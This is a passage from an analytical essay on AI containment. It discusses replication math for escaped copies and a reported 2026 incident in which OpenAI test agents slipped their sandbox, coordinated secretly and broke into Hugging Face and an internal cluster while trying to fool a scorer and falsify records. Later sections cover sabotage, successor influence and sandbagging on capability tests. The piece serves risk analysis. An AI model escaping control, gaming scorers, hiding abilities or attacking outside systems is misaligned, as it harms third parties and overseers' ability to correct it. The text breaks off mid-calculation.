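Air and colleagues cite 10 days as the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion. If each copy makes one attack a day with a success rate *p* of 33%, and runs for those 10 days, *R* is 3.3. If defenders found each copy after two days, *R* would be 0.66 and the population would shrink. Real servers are harder to break into than the ones in the test, so *p* should be lower for the same models, though a stronger model would raise it. The detection figure comes from 2024 and mostly reflects human attackers, who don't need to run a large model on the machines they enter.

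Running a copy of an AI system is conspicuous because it requires moving a very large file and then keeping expensive chips busy when their owner usually wants to use them. Air and colleagues point out that companies that work with AI do both every day, so the signs are easy to miss where suitable hardware is most common. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests. A population that doubled every hour would pass 1,000 copies within ten hours, before many security teams had met to discuss a response, but it would need 1,000 poorly defended servers with the right chips.

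An escaped system could rent servers instead of breaking into them. Its income and cloud companies' checks on their customers would then limit its spread, but a rented copy could last much longer than a hijacked one because no owner would notice a stolen server. Governments could tighten those checks, but they have less control over smaller models that fit on gaming cards, since millions of people own such hardware. A population of these smaller models would be less capable, but it would have more copies and more places to hide.

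### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that checks whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

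OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for each other through a shared internal service. They also found ways to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not allowed them to. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled a related outage did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and restarted the tests, and on July 8 the agents set up a new message board.

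By July 11 the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines and obtained some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 led the company to trace the attack to its own agents the next day.

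The intrusion went deep but did little damage. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or software, according to The Record. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. The summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had a way of producing the answer to any task. But they believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked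 only the answer, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to falsify records of their own actions to get past the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. It concluded that training had rewarded similar cheating and that the agents seldom gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The computer security academic Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agents had not really run amok. On this evidence he is right that they were not rebelling, but they still attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test in order to get a better score.

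### How close the agents came to escape

By OpenAI's account, no weights left the company. The agents sent commands to other companies' servers while the model ran on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the test runs. The agents didn't have to find or pay for their own hardware, so the incident is poor evidence about whether a system could support itself outside the company. Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and tightened access to weights generally.

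It is much better evidence about containment. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other, but they got both. No model at the time matched top experts at most intellectual work, which is what premise 1 means by human-level, and a system that did should be harder to contain. The problem was not limited to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, which it blamed on an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment.

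AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This failure differed from OpenAI's because AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

A defender of containment can answer that OpenAI was not trying very hard. It ran its models with fewer safeguards than its products have, and did not switch on the monitoring it used elsewhere. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI produced both results itself, knowing what to look for, and the METR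 and Redwood investigation did not cover its safeguards. The results make it plausible that better containment would have held these particular agents, but a leading company left it off during a test of hacking ability.

The last event, and the most worrying for the containment claim, happened in a separate test run. Agents that had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face found access keys left behind by earlier agents and gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. No independent account of that intrusion exists. An AI that controls its developer's own cluster does not need to smuggle out its weights or rent chips, because both are already there. Under premise 3's definition of escape, such a system could escape without moving, since the developer would no longer control the computers it ran on.

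Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had this route in mind when she judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 471*). The figure is hard to interpret, because the rest of the way might be much harder. The agents had control only briefly, and nothing suggests that keeping it was their goal. But the usual picture of escape, in which an AI gets out onto the internet and hides, leaves out the place where it would have the most compute, which is inside an AI company. METR had begun to study that risk before the incident, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

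### One escaped system against many defenders

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* calls an escape "irreversibly fatal". A commenter there largely disagreed, arguing that an AI as smart as a human in every respect would not be very dangerous unless it could control the world's technology. The commenter's view was that an escaped system would compete with governments, criminal groups and companies that already employ clever people, and would start out poor and with many enemies.

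Defenders would have the advantage at first. If 7,000 copies escaped and ran on 1,000 stolen chips, the developer could run about 12 million copies of the same model, or roughly 1,700 for each escaped copy. Defenders can also get court orders, call the police and disconnect machines. The escaped copies would have to spend much of their effort on staying hidden and paying to keep running, which would leave less for anything ambitious.

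Amodei is less confident. He warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same kind of misalignment could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He said this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few of the hijacked computers could run a leading model, so the botnet would not mean billions of copies. It could still steal money, hide the existing copies and threaten services that people depend on. Damage of that size would be terrible but recoverable, so it would still be "bounded" in the sense the containment claim uses. The forecast gives less support to the idea that the harm would be limited in duration, because people could repair the damage and still fail to remove its cause.

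The fatal outcome requires more, such as a weapon that kills most people or enough control over physical industry to no longer need them. Another commenter suggested that an AI would only need to damage society enough to stop people interfering with it. Even this would be hard for a few thousand expert-level workers in hiding, but less so for several hundred thousand who have had years to prepare. How long a population survives may therefore matter more than its size when it escapes.

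Defenders were slower than the agents in July. Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Open models would provide that access, but their weights are public, so they are not contained in the first place. AISI's report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap lasts, containing a human-level system would give the world less than a year before anyone could run a similar one, and defenders would have to be ready for rogue copies whether or not the original escaped.

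Being ready for an escape would mean relying on AI, and the developer's 12 million copies would help only if they followed instructions. An escaped misaligned system would have the same goals as every copy still working for its developer, including any assigned to hunt it. The July agents provide mixed evidence about how such copies would behave. Some read the message board and refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. One agent recognised that an attack on Hugging Face would be unauthorised but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

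## The access that useful work requires

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from OpenAI's own machines. They did not have to escape, because they had found a way onto the internet. Under Premise 4, the developer limits what a contained system can reach, which it could do by allowing no access at all. But most useful work requires some access, and any access that makes an AI more useful also gives a misaligned one more ways to do harm.

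### Five levels of access

An access assumption can place a contained system at any of these levels:

| Access | Work it makes possible | Harm it makes possible without escape |
|---|---|---|
| Answering fixed questions | Advice, proofs, designs on paper | False or slanted answers that people act on |
| Running code on isolated machines | Tested software, simulations, data analysis | Hidden flaws in software that people install elsewhere |
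| Using the internet | Up-to-date research, purchases, online services | Break-ins, fraud, malicious software |
| Contact with many people | Managing projects, teaching, negotiating | Manipulating people, or recruiting them to act for it |
| Working on the developer's training systems | AI research, including safety research | Sabotaged research, hidden goals in future models |

An AI that only answers questions can do harm only if someone acts on a bad answer. If it is also given isolated machines, it can test its work, but people still decide what leaves those machines. With internet access, it can affect outsiders directly. Fortune (2026) reported evidence in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover.

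Developers can also be wrong about how much access they have given an AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a test that Anthropic believed was offline.

A system does not have to pass through the levels in order. A chatbot may talk to millions of people without being able to open a web page, and an AI that works on training systems may have no connection to the outside world. Blocking the network therefore does not prevent the access in the last row of the table, which most directly threatens premise 2.

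### Developing a drug at each level

Suppose a company wants a human-level AI to develop a drug for heart disease. If the AI is sealed off and can only give advice, chemists describe a protein involved in the disease, and the AI proposes molecules that might block it. People make and test the molecules, then include the results in their next question. The AI could propose something harmful, but ordinary safety tests would catch many of these proposals.

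If the AI can run code on isolated machines, it can simulate thousands of molecules before it proposes any. It can also analyse data from patients, though a skewed analysis would be harder to notice than a poisonous molecule. With internet access, the AI can read new studies, order ingredients and book time in automated laboratories, but it could also order ingredients for other purposes. If it can contact people, it can instruct contractors, recruit hospitals for trials and answer regulators' questions. Those people might then depend on the AI for both the evidence and its interpretation.

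With access to training systems, the AI could use the laboratory results to train a specialised model that predicts which molecules are toxic. That model might be very useful, but the same chips and software could also train a more capable version of the AI.

A major drawback of isolation is the time spent waiting for people to carry messages. Suppose the project needs 200 rounds of testing, and each takes five days in the laboratory plus three days for someone to report the results and approve the next order. The rounds would take 1,600 days. If the AI dealt with the laboratory directly, they would take 1,000 days, saving about 20 months. But if trials in patients then took six years either way, the whole project would be only 16% shorter. Some knowledge takes even longer to gain. Anthropic points out that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

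A company might accept that delay for a drug, since it is short compared with a six-year trial. Software has no such trial, so delays from isolation matter more. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged (added to the company's shared code) stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, including the period when engineers copied suggestions from a chatbot. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when models worked alone for longer. The models were also getting better, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from access. But an AI that can't run its code can't see where the code fails, so a person has to find the mistakes and report them.

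### What AI companies allow in-house

Leading AI companies have moved far beyond sealed systems that only give advice. Anthropic once considered it unthinkable to give Claude enough access to take down internal services, according to Feedbagel's *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products*, a summary of a company post. Within about a year, such access had become routine because it made developers more productive.

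Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs and found the cause in about two hours, which would have taken a person two or three days. An AI confined to isolated machines could not have run these tests.

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to a post on Redwood Research's blog, the share of code is a poor measure of usefulness because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value, so engineers might be less than twice as productive even if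 AI wrote 90% of the code.

OpenAI's agents also work on training. Between January and August 2026, their daily output per researcher grew by 198,200 tokens for research and infrastructure code and by 133,100 tokens for launching, monitoring and debugging runs, according to 龙玥's article *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. By Epoch AI's conversion of 30,000 tokens to an hour of human thinking, the increase for runs equals more than four hours per researcher per day, although models often need more tokens than people for the same work.

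Outsiders often have not seen the models that have this access. Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used Model 2, a model the company has no plan to release. In the report that described Model 2, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report also includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive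 resources.

### A hand in the successor

Premise 2 rules out even substantial help with a successor, but Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models this way. As a test, Anthropic has each new Claude model rewrite the code that trains a small AI model so that the code runs faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup in real training.

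According to SiliconANGLE, staff also use Model 2 to generate training data, so it helps determine what later models learn. In February, Fortune (2026) described models as "materially helping to build more advanced iterations of themselves". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the help is substantial.

A defender could narrow premise 2 to rule out only successors that an AI builds by itself or in secret. The narrower premise may well be true of current systems, but it protects people much less, because they would be building a more capable AI with help from a system whose goals they do not trust, and that system could influence the new one's goals. An AI that writes its successor's training data might pass on its own goals, which weakens the reason Salib gave for AIs to hold back.

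The containment claim is attractive partly because a contained system might help make later AI safe. Safety research often involves training models, so a developer that instead kept the system away from AI research would lose some of that help. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

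To do that work, the agents had to form hypotheses, test them and share their findings with each other, which an AI limited to answering fixed questions could not have done. OpenAI also writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". A developer could limit the risk by allowing experiments only on small models. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the developer would eventually need larger experiments to find out whether a safety method worked.

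### Harm without leaving the building

In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview that listed six main ways in which the model might contribute to serious harm. Four of them require no escape:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
- putting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models

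An AI could also persuade staff to do something harmful for it. A human-level system would be about as persuasive as the best human salespeople and negotiators, and it might know its audience better than they know theirs. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack channels so that it could review a draft risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An AI with that access could learn who approves what, who is under pressure and who already agrees with it.

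There is some evidence that current models are willing to manipulate. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, when instructed in tests to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers. The finding does not show how often such a model would succeed with employees who know what it is and have been warned about it.

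An AI might not need to succeed often at persuading people. Suppose it talks to 1,000 employees and has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of persuading each to break an important rule. The chance that at least one agrees is 63%. If the harmful step needs approval from any two employees, the chance falls to 26%. If it needs approval from two particular people, the chance is one in a million. A company is much safer if it decides in advance who must approve a step than if it lets the AI find its own approvers.

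Colleagues may also be less likely to notice a strange plan. One Anthropic employee said that people at work used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and now ask Claude. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that colleagues have fewer chances to hear what others are planning.

### Whether people can check the work

Flawed research could do more damage than a single persuaded employee, because other work builds on it. The best protection is to check the work, which is often easier than doing it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. If checking each fix took an hour, a person could check them all in about 20 working weeks, a tenth of that time. The fall in errors is also easy to measure, but measuring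 it would not show whether any of the fixes also did something else.

But people miss many flaws, even when nobody is trying to fool them. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had let through, and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third before they reached users. Those bugs were presumably accidents, and a flaw that an expert hid on purpose should be harder to find.

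Anthropic also says human review has become a bottleneck. If reviewers spent the same total time as in 2024 on eight times as much code, they would spend an eighth as long on each line. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

The company has responded by using Claude to check Claude's work. Claude reviews proposed changes to the code, and a Claude model judges whether other Claude models completed their tasks. When Mythos 5 reviewed the draft risk report, it spent 24 minutes and began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. It judged the section it reviewed largely faithful, but in a criticism that Anthropic published, it wrote that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", as The Next Web reports.

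This is a good sign about Mythos 5, but it would not reassure someone who suspected the reviewer was misaligned. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots and goals, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. A misaligned model would also write an honest review if it were waiting for a more important occasion to deceive.

An AI can also do harm without writing anything false, by steering people towards unproductive work. Anthropic examined 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers who don't know whether they have taken a wrong turn cannot easily tell good advice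 from bad, and the results of following bad advice would look like ordinary dead ends in research.

Designs for new technology raise a further problem, because the people who build something may not understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blacksmith who builds a refrigerator by following the plans perfectly, without knowing why it gets cold or what else it might do. The example fits superhuman AI better than human-level AI, because top experts in a field should be able to follow the reasoning of a system that is no better than they are.

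They might still lack the time. A thousand copies working at human pace for a year produce a thousand years of work, possibly drawing on a dozen fields that no one person has mastered in full. Testing already lets people rely on aircraft and other machines that no individual fully understands. It works well for accidental faults but less well for a flaw that a designer has timed to appear after the tests end. If the heart drug damaged the liver only after ten years, a six-year trial would not show it.

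### Allowing only harmless tasks

A developer could try to avoid these problems by building very capable AI but using it only for tasks that seem safe. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this idea in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on their book's companion site. Years ago, senior figures in AI suggested to them that a persuasive AI could convince politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. It would only have to talk, so it would not need robots or a biology laboratory.

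Yudkowsky and Soares object to manipulating politicians on ethical grounds, and also think the plan defeats itself. People can already present good arguments, so the AI would be needed only if those weren't enough. It would then have to change the minds of people who know its reputation and have good reason to avoid it. That would require a detailed understanding of how people think and react, which the AI could also use for other purposes. They compare this to training an AI to drive red cars and relying on it being unable to drive blue ones.

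The argument is convincing about superhuman persuasion, but premise 1 excludes that. A human-level AI could write honest briefings and answer politicians' questions as well as a very good lobbyist, without having any special power over the politicians. It would be safer than the AI in the original proposal but less useful, since good lobbyists already exist.

Another version of the proposal confines the AI to mathematical proofs. People choose a statement, the AI looks for a proof, and a simple trusted program checks each step, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which statement would be worth proving. A proof that an AI is "safe to use" would require a mathematical definition of that phrase, and anyone who could write one might know enough to build a safe AI directly. They describe a "shell game" in which people imagine a narrow AI when they discuss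 its dangers and a nearly unrestricted one when they discuss its benefits.

Their standard for usefulness is again whether the AI could stop every other developer from building a dangerous one. Proofs can be valuable without meeting that standard. For example, a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of security flaw would help defenders, and people can often state precisely what they want to prove. Whether a contained system must do more than this to be worth building depends on whether an AI can be capable enough to be useful but limited enough to contain.

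Their objection about checking applies to AI well below superhuman ability. Proofs are easy to verify because the rules are complete before the work starts. There is no complete set of rules for judging a drug, a safety method or an AI policy strategy, and people may learn whether it was sound only after they have relied on it. Automatic scoring does not solve this, because an AI can target the scorer, as the agents did in July. A developer could still restrict its AI to proofs and sealed advice, but would have to give up most of the coding and research that Anthropic and OpenAI now use their models for.

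## Whether a system can be useful enough and still too weak to take over

A developer that wants more from its AI than proofs and sealed advice has to give it more access, and then relies on the AI being too weak to take over with that access. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the range of ability where this works the sweet spot. AI systems are in it if two conditions hold:

- They are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to deal with misaligned AI, provided that people can get them to do the work.
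- They have no way of disempowering humanity with more than a trivial chance of success, given the countermeasures that people have taken.

Carlsmith wants such systems to help people make new AI safe, measure and forecast its risks, and hold back its development when necessary.

### Why a pause would be worth most there

Carlsmith worries that AI labour will speed up research on AI capabilities. If safety research still depends mostly on people when that happens, he expects AI to pass beyond human control quickly unless someone slows it down.

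Suppose companies and governments could agree to halt AI progress for two years and no longer. If they paused before the sweet spot, safety researchers would gain two years of mostly human work. If they paused inside it, the researchers would also have the work of a very large number of AI copies. If they paused after it, the researchers would be working with systems that could take over, and would have to trust those systems not to. Carlsmith isn't sure that the total time available for pausing is fixed, because early pauses might make later ones easier. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment.

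Stopping at the sweet spot is also frightening. Systems there might be unable to take over only because of countermeasures, and someone could use them to advance capabilities quickly. The sweet spot may not exist, if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful or at the same time. Even if it exists, AI might pass through it too quickly, or people might fail to get good safety work out of the systems or not realise that they had reached it.

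The period in which AI is useful enough but still too weak to take over could be short. Suppose AI becomes useful enough when it can finish month-long tasks and dangerous when it can finish year-long ones. These thresholds are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues, so the period would last about 13 months. If the AI systems available during that period made AI research go twice as fast, it would last six or seven months.

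### The upper limit depends on the world's defences

The level of ability at which AI could take over depends partly on the defences it faces. A model might be able to do far more against badly secured computers than against well-secured ones. Carlsmith gives examples of defences that AI could help to build, including software that has been proved secure, monitoring for rogue AI, tools that detect manipulation, and faster diagnosis and vaccines for new diseases. Systems in the sweet spot could therefore widen it by strengthening these defences. The sweet spot may also begin at different levels of ability for different kinds of work. For instance, AI might be able to help rivals negotiate an agreement before it could do alignment research.

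But people often take years to adopt a defence after someone has invented it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. Faster research would not have shortened most of that delay.

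A developer also cannot install defences on other people's machines. It can control its own AI's access and test its abilities, but whether the AI could take over depends partly on what power companies, hospitals and governments have done to protect their own systems.

### The 2025 exchange about solving alignment

Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use of AI in the sweet spot. In 2025, a writer on LessWrong argued that there is probably no sweet spot for this use. The writer said that being "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to successfully rebel" looked like "an unstable equilibrium at best".

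Ryan Greenblatt gave an example in which AI outperforms top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that can be done on a computer. The writer replied that AI this skilled, if it were also as fast and widely deployed as present models, might be able to take over the world.

Such an AI would also discover that it was misaligned. Instructions always contain conflicts and gaps, so an AI that does long research projects has to be good at weighing competing aims. If it then spends the equivalent of years thinking about what drives AI systems, it will eventually examine its own goals. The writer doubted that less capable AI could make meaningful progress on alignment. Even if some level of ability were both sufficient and safe, the range would be narrow, current methods could not reliably produce an AI within it, and the leading companies would not stop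 there.

Greenblatt replied that he had never relied on misaligned AIs failing to notice that they were misaligned. He expects people to get "pretty helpful labor" from them while still keeping them under control. He did not claim that AI too weak to rebel could do all safety research. If people hand all of that research to an AI and act on its recommendations, the AI is almost by definition in a position to take over.

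For that later stage, Greenblatt relies on the AI having good goals. He thinks a system only just capable enough for the job may be much easier to align than one far beyond humans. The weaker system would have to pursue its developers' aims reliably on work they can't easily check, but it would not need a perfect grasp of human values. He thinks dedicated effort could achieve this, and that it might even happen by default. The writer answered that nobody knows how to give any AI specific goals, and that whoever learned to do it properly for a weak system would have solved most of the problem for a superhuman one.

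| Question | The writer | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Could a misaligned AI that does all safety research take over? | Probably | Yes, almost by definition |
| Can weaker AI, under control, make real progress on safety? | Not on alignment | Yes, but it can't do everything |
| Would AI slightly better than top experts be misaligned? | Very probably, with present methods | Perhaps not |
| Does partial success at alignment make capable AI safer? | Hardly at all | Yes, if the AI reliably does what people intend |

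So neither of them expects an AI that can do all of alignment research to be too weak to take over. This limits what we can expect from containment, because Greenblatt expects at most partial help from an AI with the wrong goals.

The value of partial help depends partly on what alignment requires. Another commenter compared the problem to an excavation, where enough labour will clear the sand but there may be bedrock underneath that only a breakthrough of genius could get through. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment did a good deal of the first kind of work when they beat two human researchers on a real safety problem. But that problem came with a score that showed them when they were making progress, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could make such a breakthrough.

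Whether a system is useful enough also depends on how much the same AI speeds up capabilities research. If AI did 80% of safety research and 95% of capabilities research, and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to five times for safety and twenty times for capabilities. Carlsmith worries that AI could automate capabilities research well before it is much use for safety. The worry seems justified, because a higher benchmark score is easier to recognise than a safer system.

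### Barak's objection that there will be no gap

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak considers a plan to build an AI that is an expert in AI research, have it solve the alignment problem, and then deploy safe AI. The plan needs a period when the expert AI exists but powerful AI agents are not yet widely used. Barak expects no such period, because many companies in many countries are developing and deploying AI at once, and both its abilities and its use in the economy advance unevenly. People might recognise only in retrospect that AI had become as capable as humans, much as governments declare recessions after they have begun. By the time a superhuman safety researcher existed, AI would already be doing work throughout society where it could cause great harm.

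The events of 2026 fit this prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI gave models access to computing clusters and training runs while those models were still worse than experts at judging research. Such early access lowers the level of ability an AI needs to take over, because it doesn't have to break into systems that people have already connected it to. Well-behaved AIs that compete in the economy have the opposite effect, because they leave rogue AIs fewer easy ways to gain money and influence. Carlsmith mentions this effect but doubts that it is the best focus for safety efforts.

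Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea from an AI scientist would make AI safe. He compares AI safety to computer security, which depends on many layers of protection that people have to build in advance. He would therefore devote a fixed and fairly high share of compute to safety at every stage. This is reasonable if the stages overlap, but it means giving up on finding a safe level at which to stop and prepare.

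### Better than experts at proofs, worse at judgement

The idea of a sweet spot suggests that AI ability increases along a single scale. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay called this "obviously an oversimplification", though acceptable in a simple model. Carlsmith replied that he chose simplicity knowing what it left out.

A single scale of capability leaves out how uneven AI systems' abilities are. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Yet when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it saw the kind of poor judgement that a good research supervisor would correct. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about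 which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. Anthropic described its newer internal Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others.

Suppose a top expert scores 100 at every skill, and a system scores 150 at hacking and 50 at research judgement. Its average of 100 puts it at human level on a single scale. But a research project needs good work at every stage, and poor judgement would hold back everything the system tried to do alone. To attack, the system needs only one method that works, and it may be able to choose one that relies mainly on hacking, so it could become dangerous before it became very useful.

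Taking over the world, however, is a long project that needs good judgement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a scorer while mistaken about what it checked. Poor judgement therefore gives some protection against a successful takeover, but much less against a failed attempt that does serious damage. Developers also have more commercial reason to fix this weakness than any other.

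### Setting a limit on each ability

Uneven ability might also be an advantage, if developers could choose where a system was weak. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes that they set a separate limit on each ability, so that a system is strong in what its work needs and weak in whatever would make that strength dangerous. The post includes these examples:

| System | Abilities it needs | Abilities it must lack |
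|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs | Understanding the literature, planning searches for molecules, designing tests | Good understanding of human psychology, skill at copying itself or escaping |
| Guide for a surgical robot | Making plans that people can follow and that obey strict limits | Understanding its simulator well enough to break it |
| Software engineer | Writing and testing software | Escaping, improving itself, planting backdoors |

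The laboratory assistant is the most convincing of these. A developer could train it on chemistry and biology and leave out most of what people have written about politics and society. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already helps biologists a great deal without posing a threat of takeover. A software engineer that is useful but too weak to take over is much harder to imagine. An engineer has to know what a backdoor looks like to find and repair one, and can use the same knowledge to plant one. The post calls a field high-risk when the abilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that cause unacceptable damage, and it warns that such fields are common.

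It is uncertain whether a general system can be strong in some abilities and kept weak in others. Some evidence suggests that it can. The post notes that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after someone explained how. Some people also have a specific difficulty, such as dyslexia, that leaves their general intelligence intact. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that many abilities share a common source. Developers also did not plan the gaps in current models. These gaps may close as models improve, and the tools and software around a model can fill them.

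The post therefore adds another layer of protection by requiring that people be able to notice harmful effects and stop them in time, which they can do only in a field they understand well. This excludes automating AI safety research, the work Carlsmith most wants AI for, except for parts that people can reliably check. Bounded systems could still do some of the other things on his list, such as improving vaccines, and so strengthen the world's defences before more general systems arrive. But they would not match top experts at most intellectual work, so they would not be human-level AI, and their safety would be no evidence that human-level AI could be contained.

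### The argument from inability

To know that a system is below the dangerous level, people need to measure what it can do. A developer can argue that a system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. To make this argument from inability, the developer works out which abilities a catastrophe would require, tests the system for them, and shows that it falls short by a comfortable margin. The argument suits the containment claim because it doesn't depend on the system's goals.

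Tests can show that a system is too weak to take over only while they are too hard for it. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability from the results. METR still believed that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR also tried and failed in June to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own.

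When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic's information is still evidence, and a developer knows its own models best, but outsiders who rely on it are no longer measuring the limit themselves.

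A more basic weakness is that a test shows what a system can do only if the system tries. A misaligned system that was capable of a takeover would have a reason to do badly on purpose. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, and that a test misses the ability 5% of the time when the system does its best. If the system fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to

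0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that a system with the ability would hide it. A capable system then fails the test with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and after a failure the chance that it has the ability is

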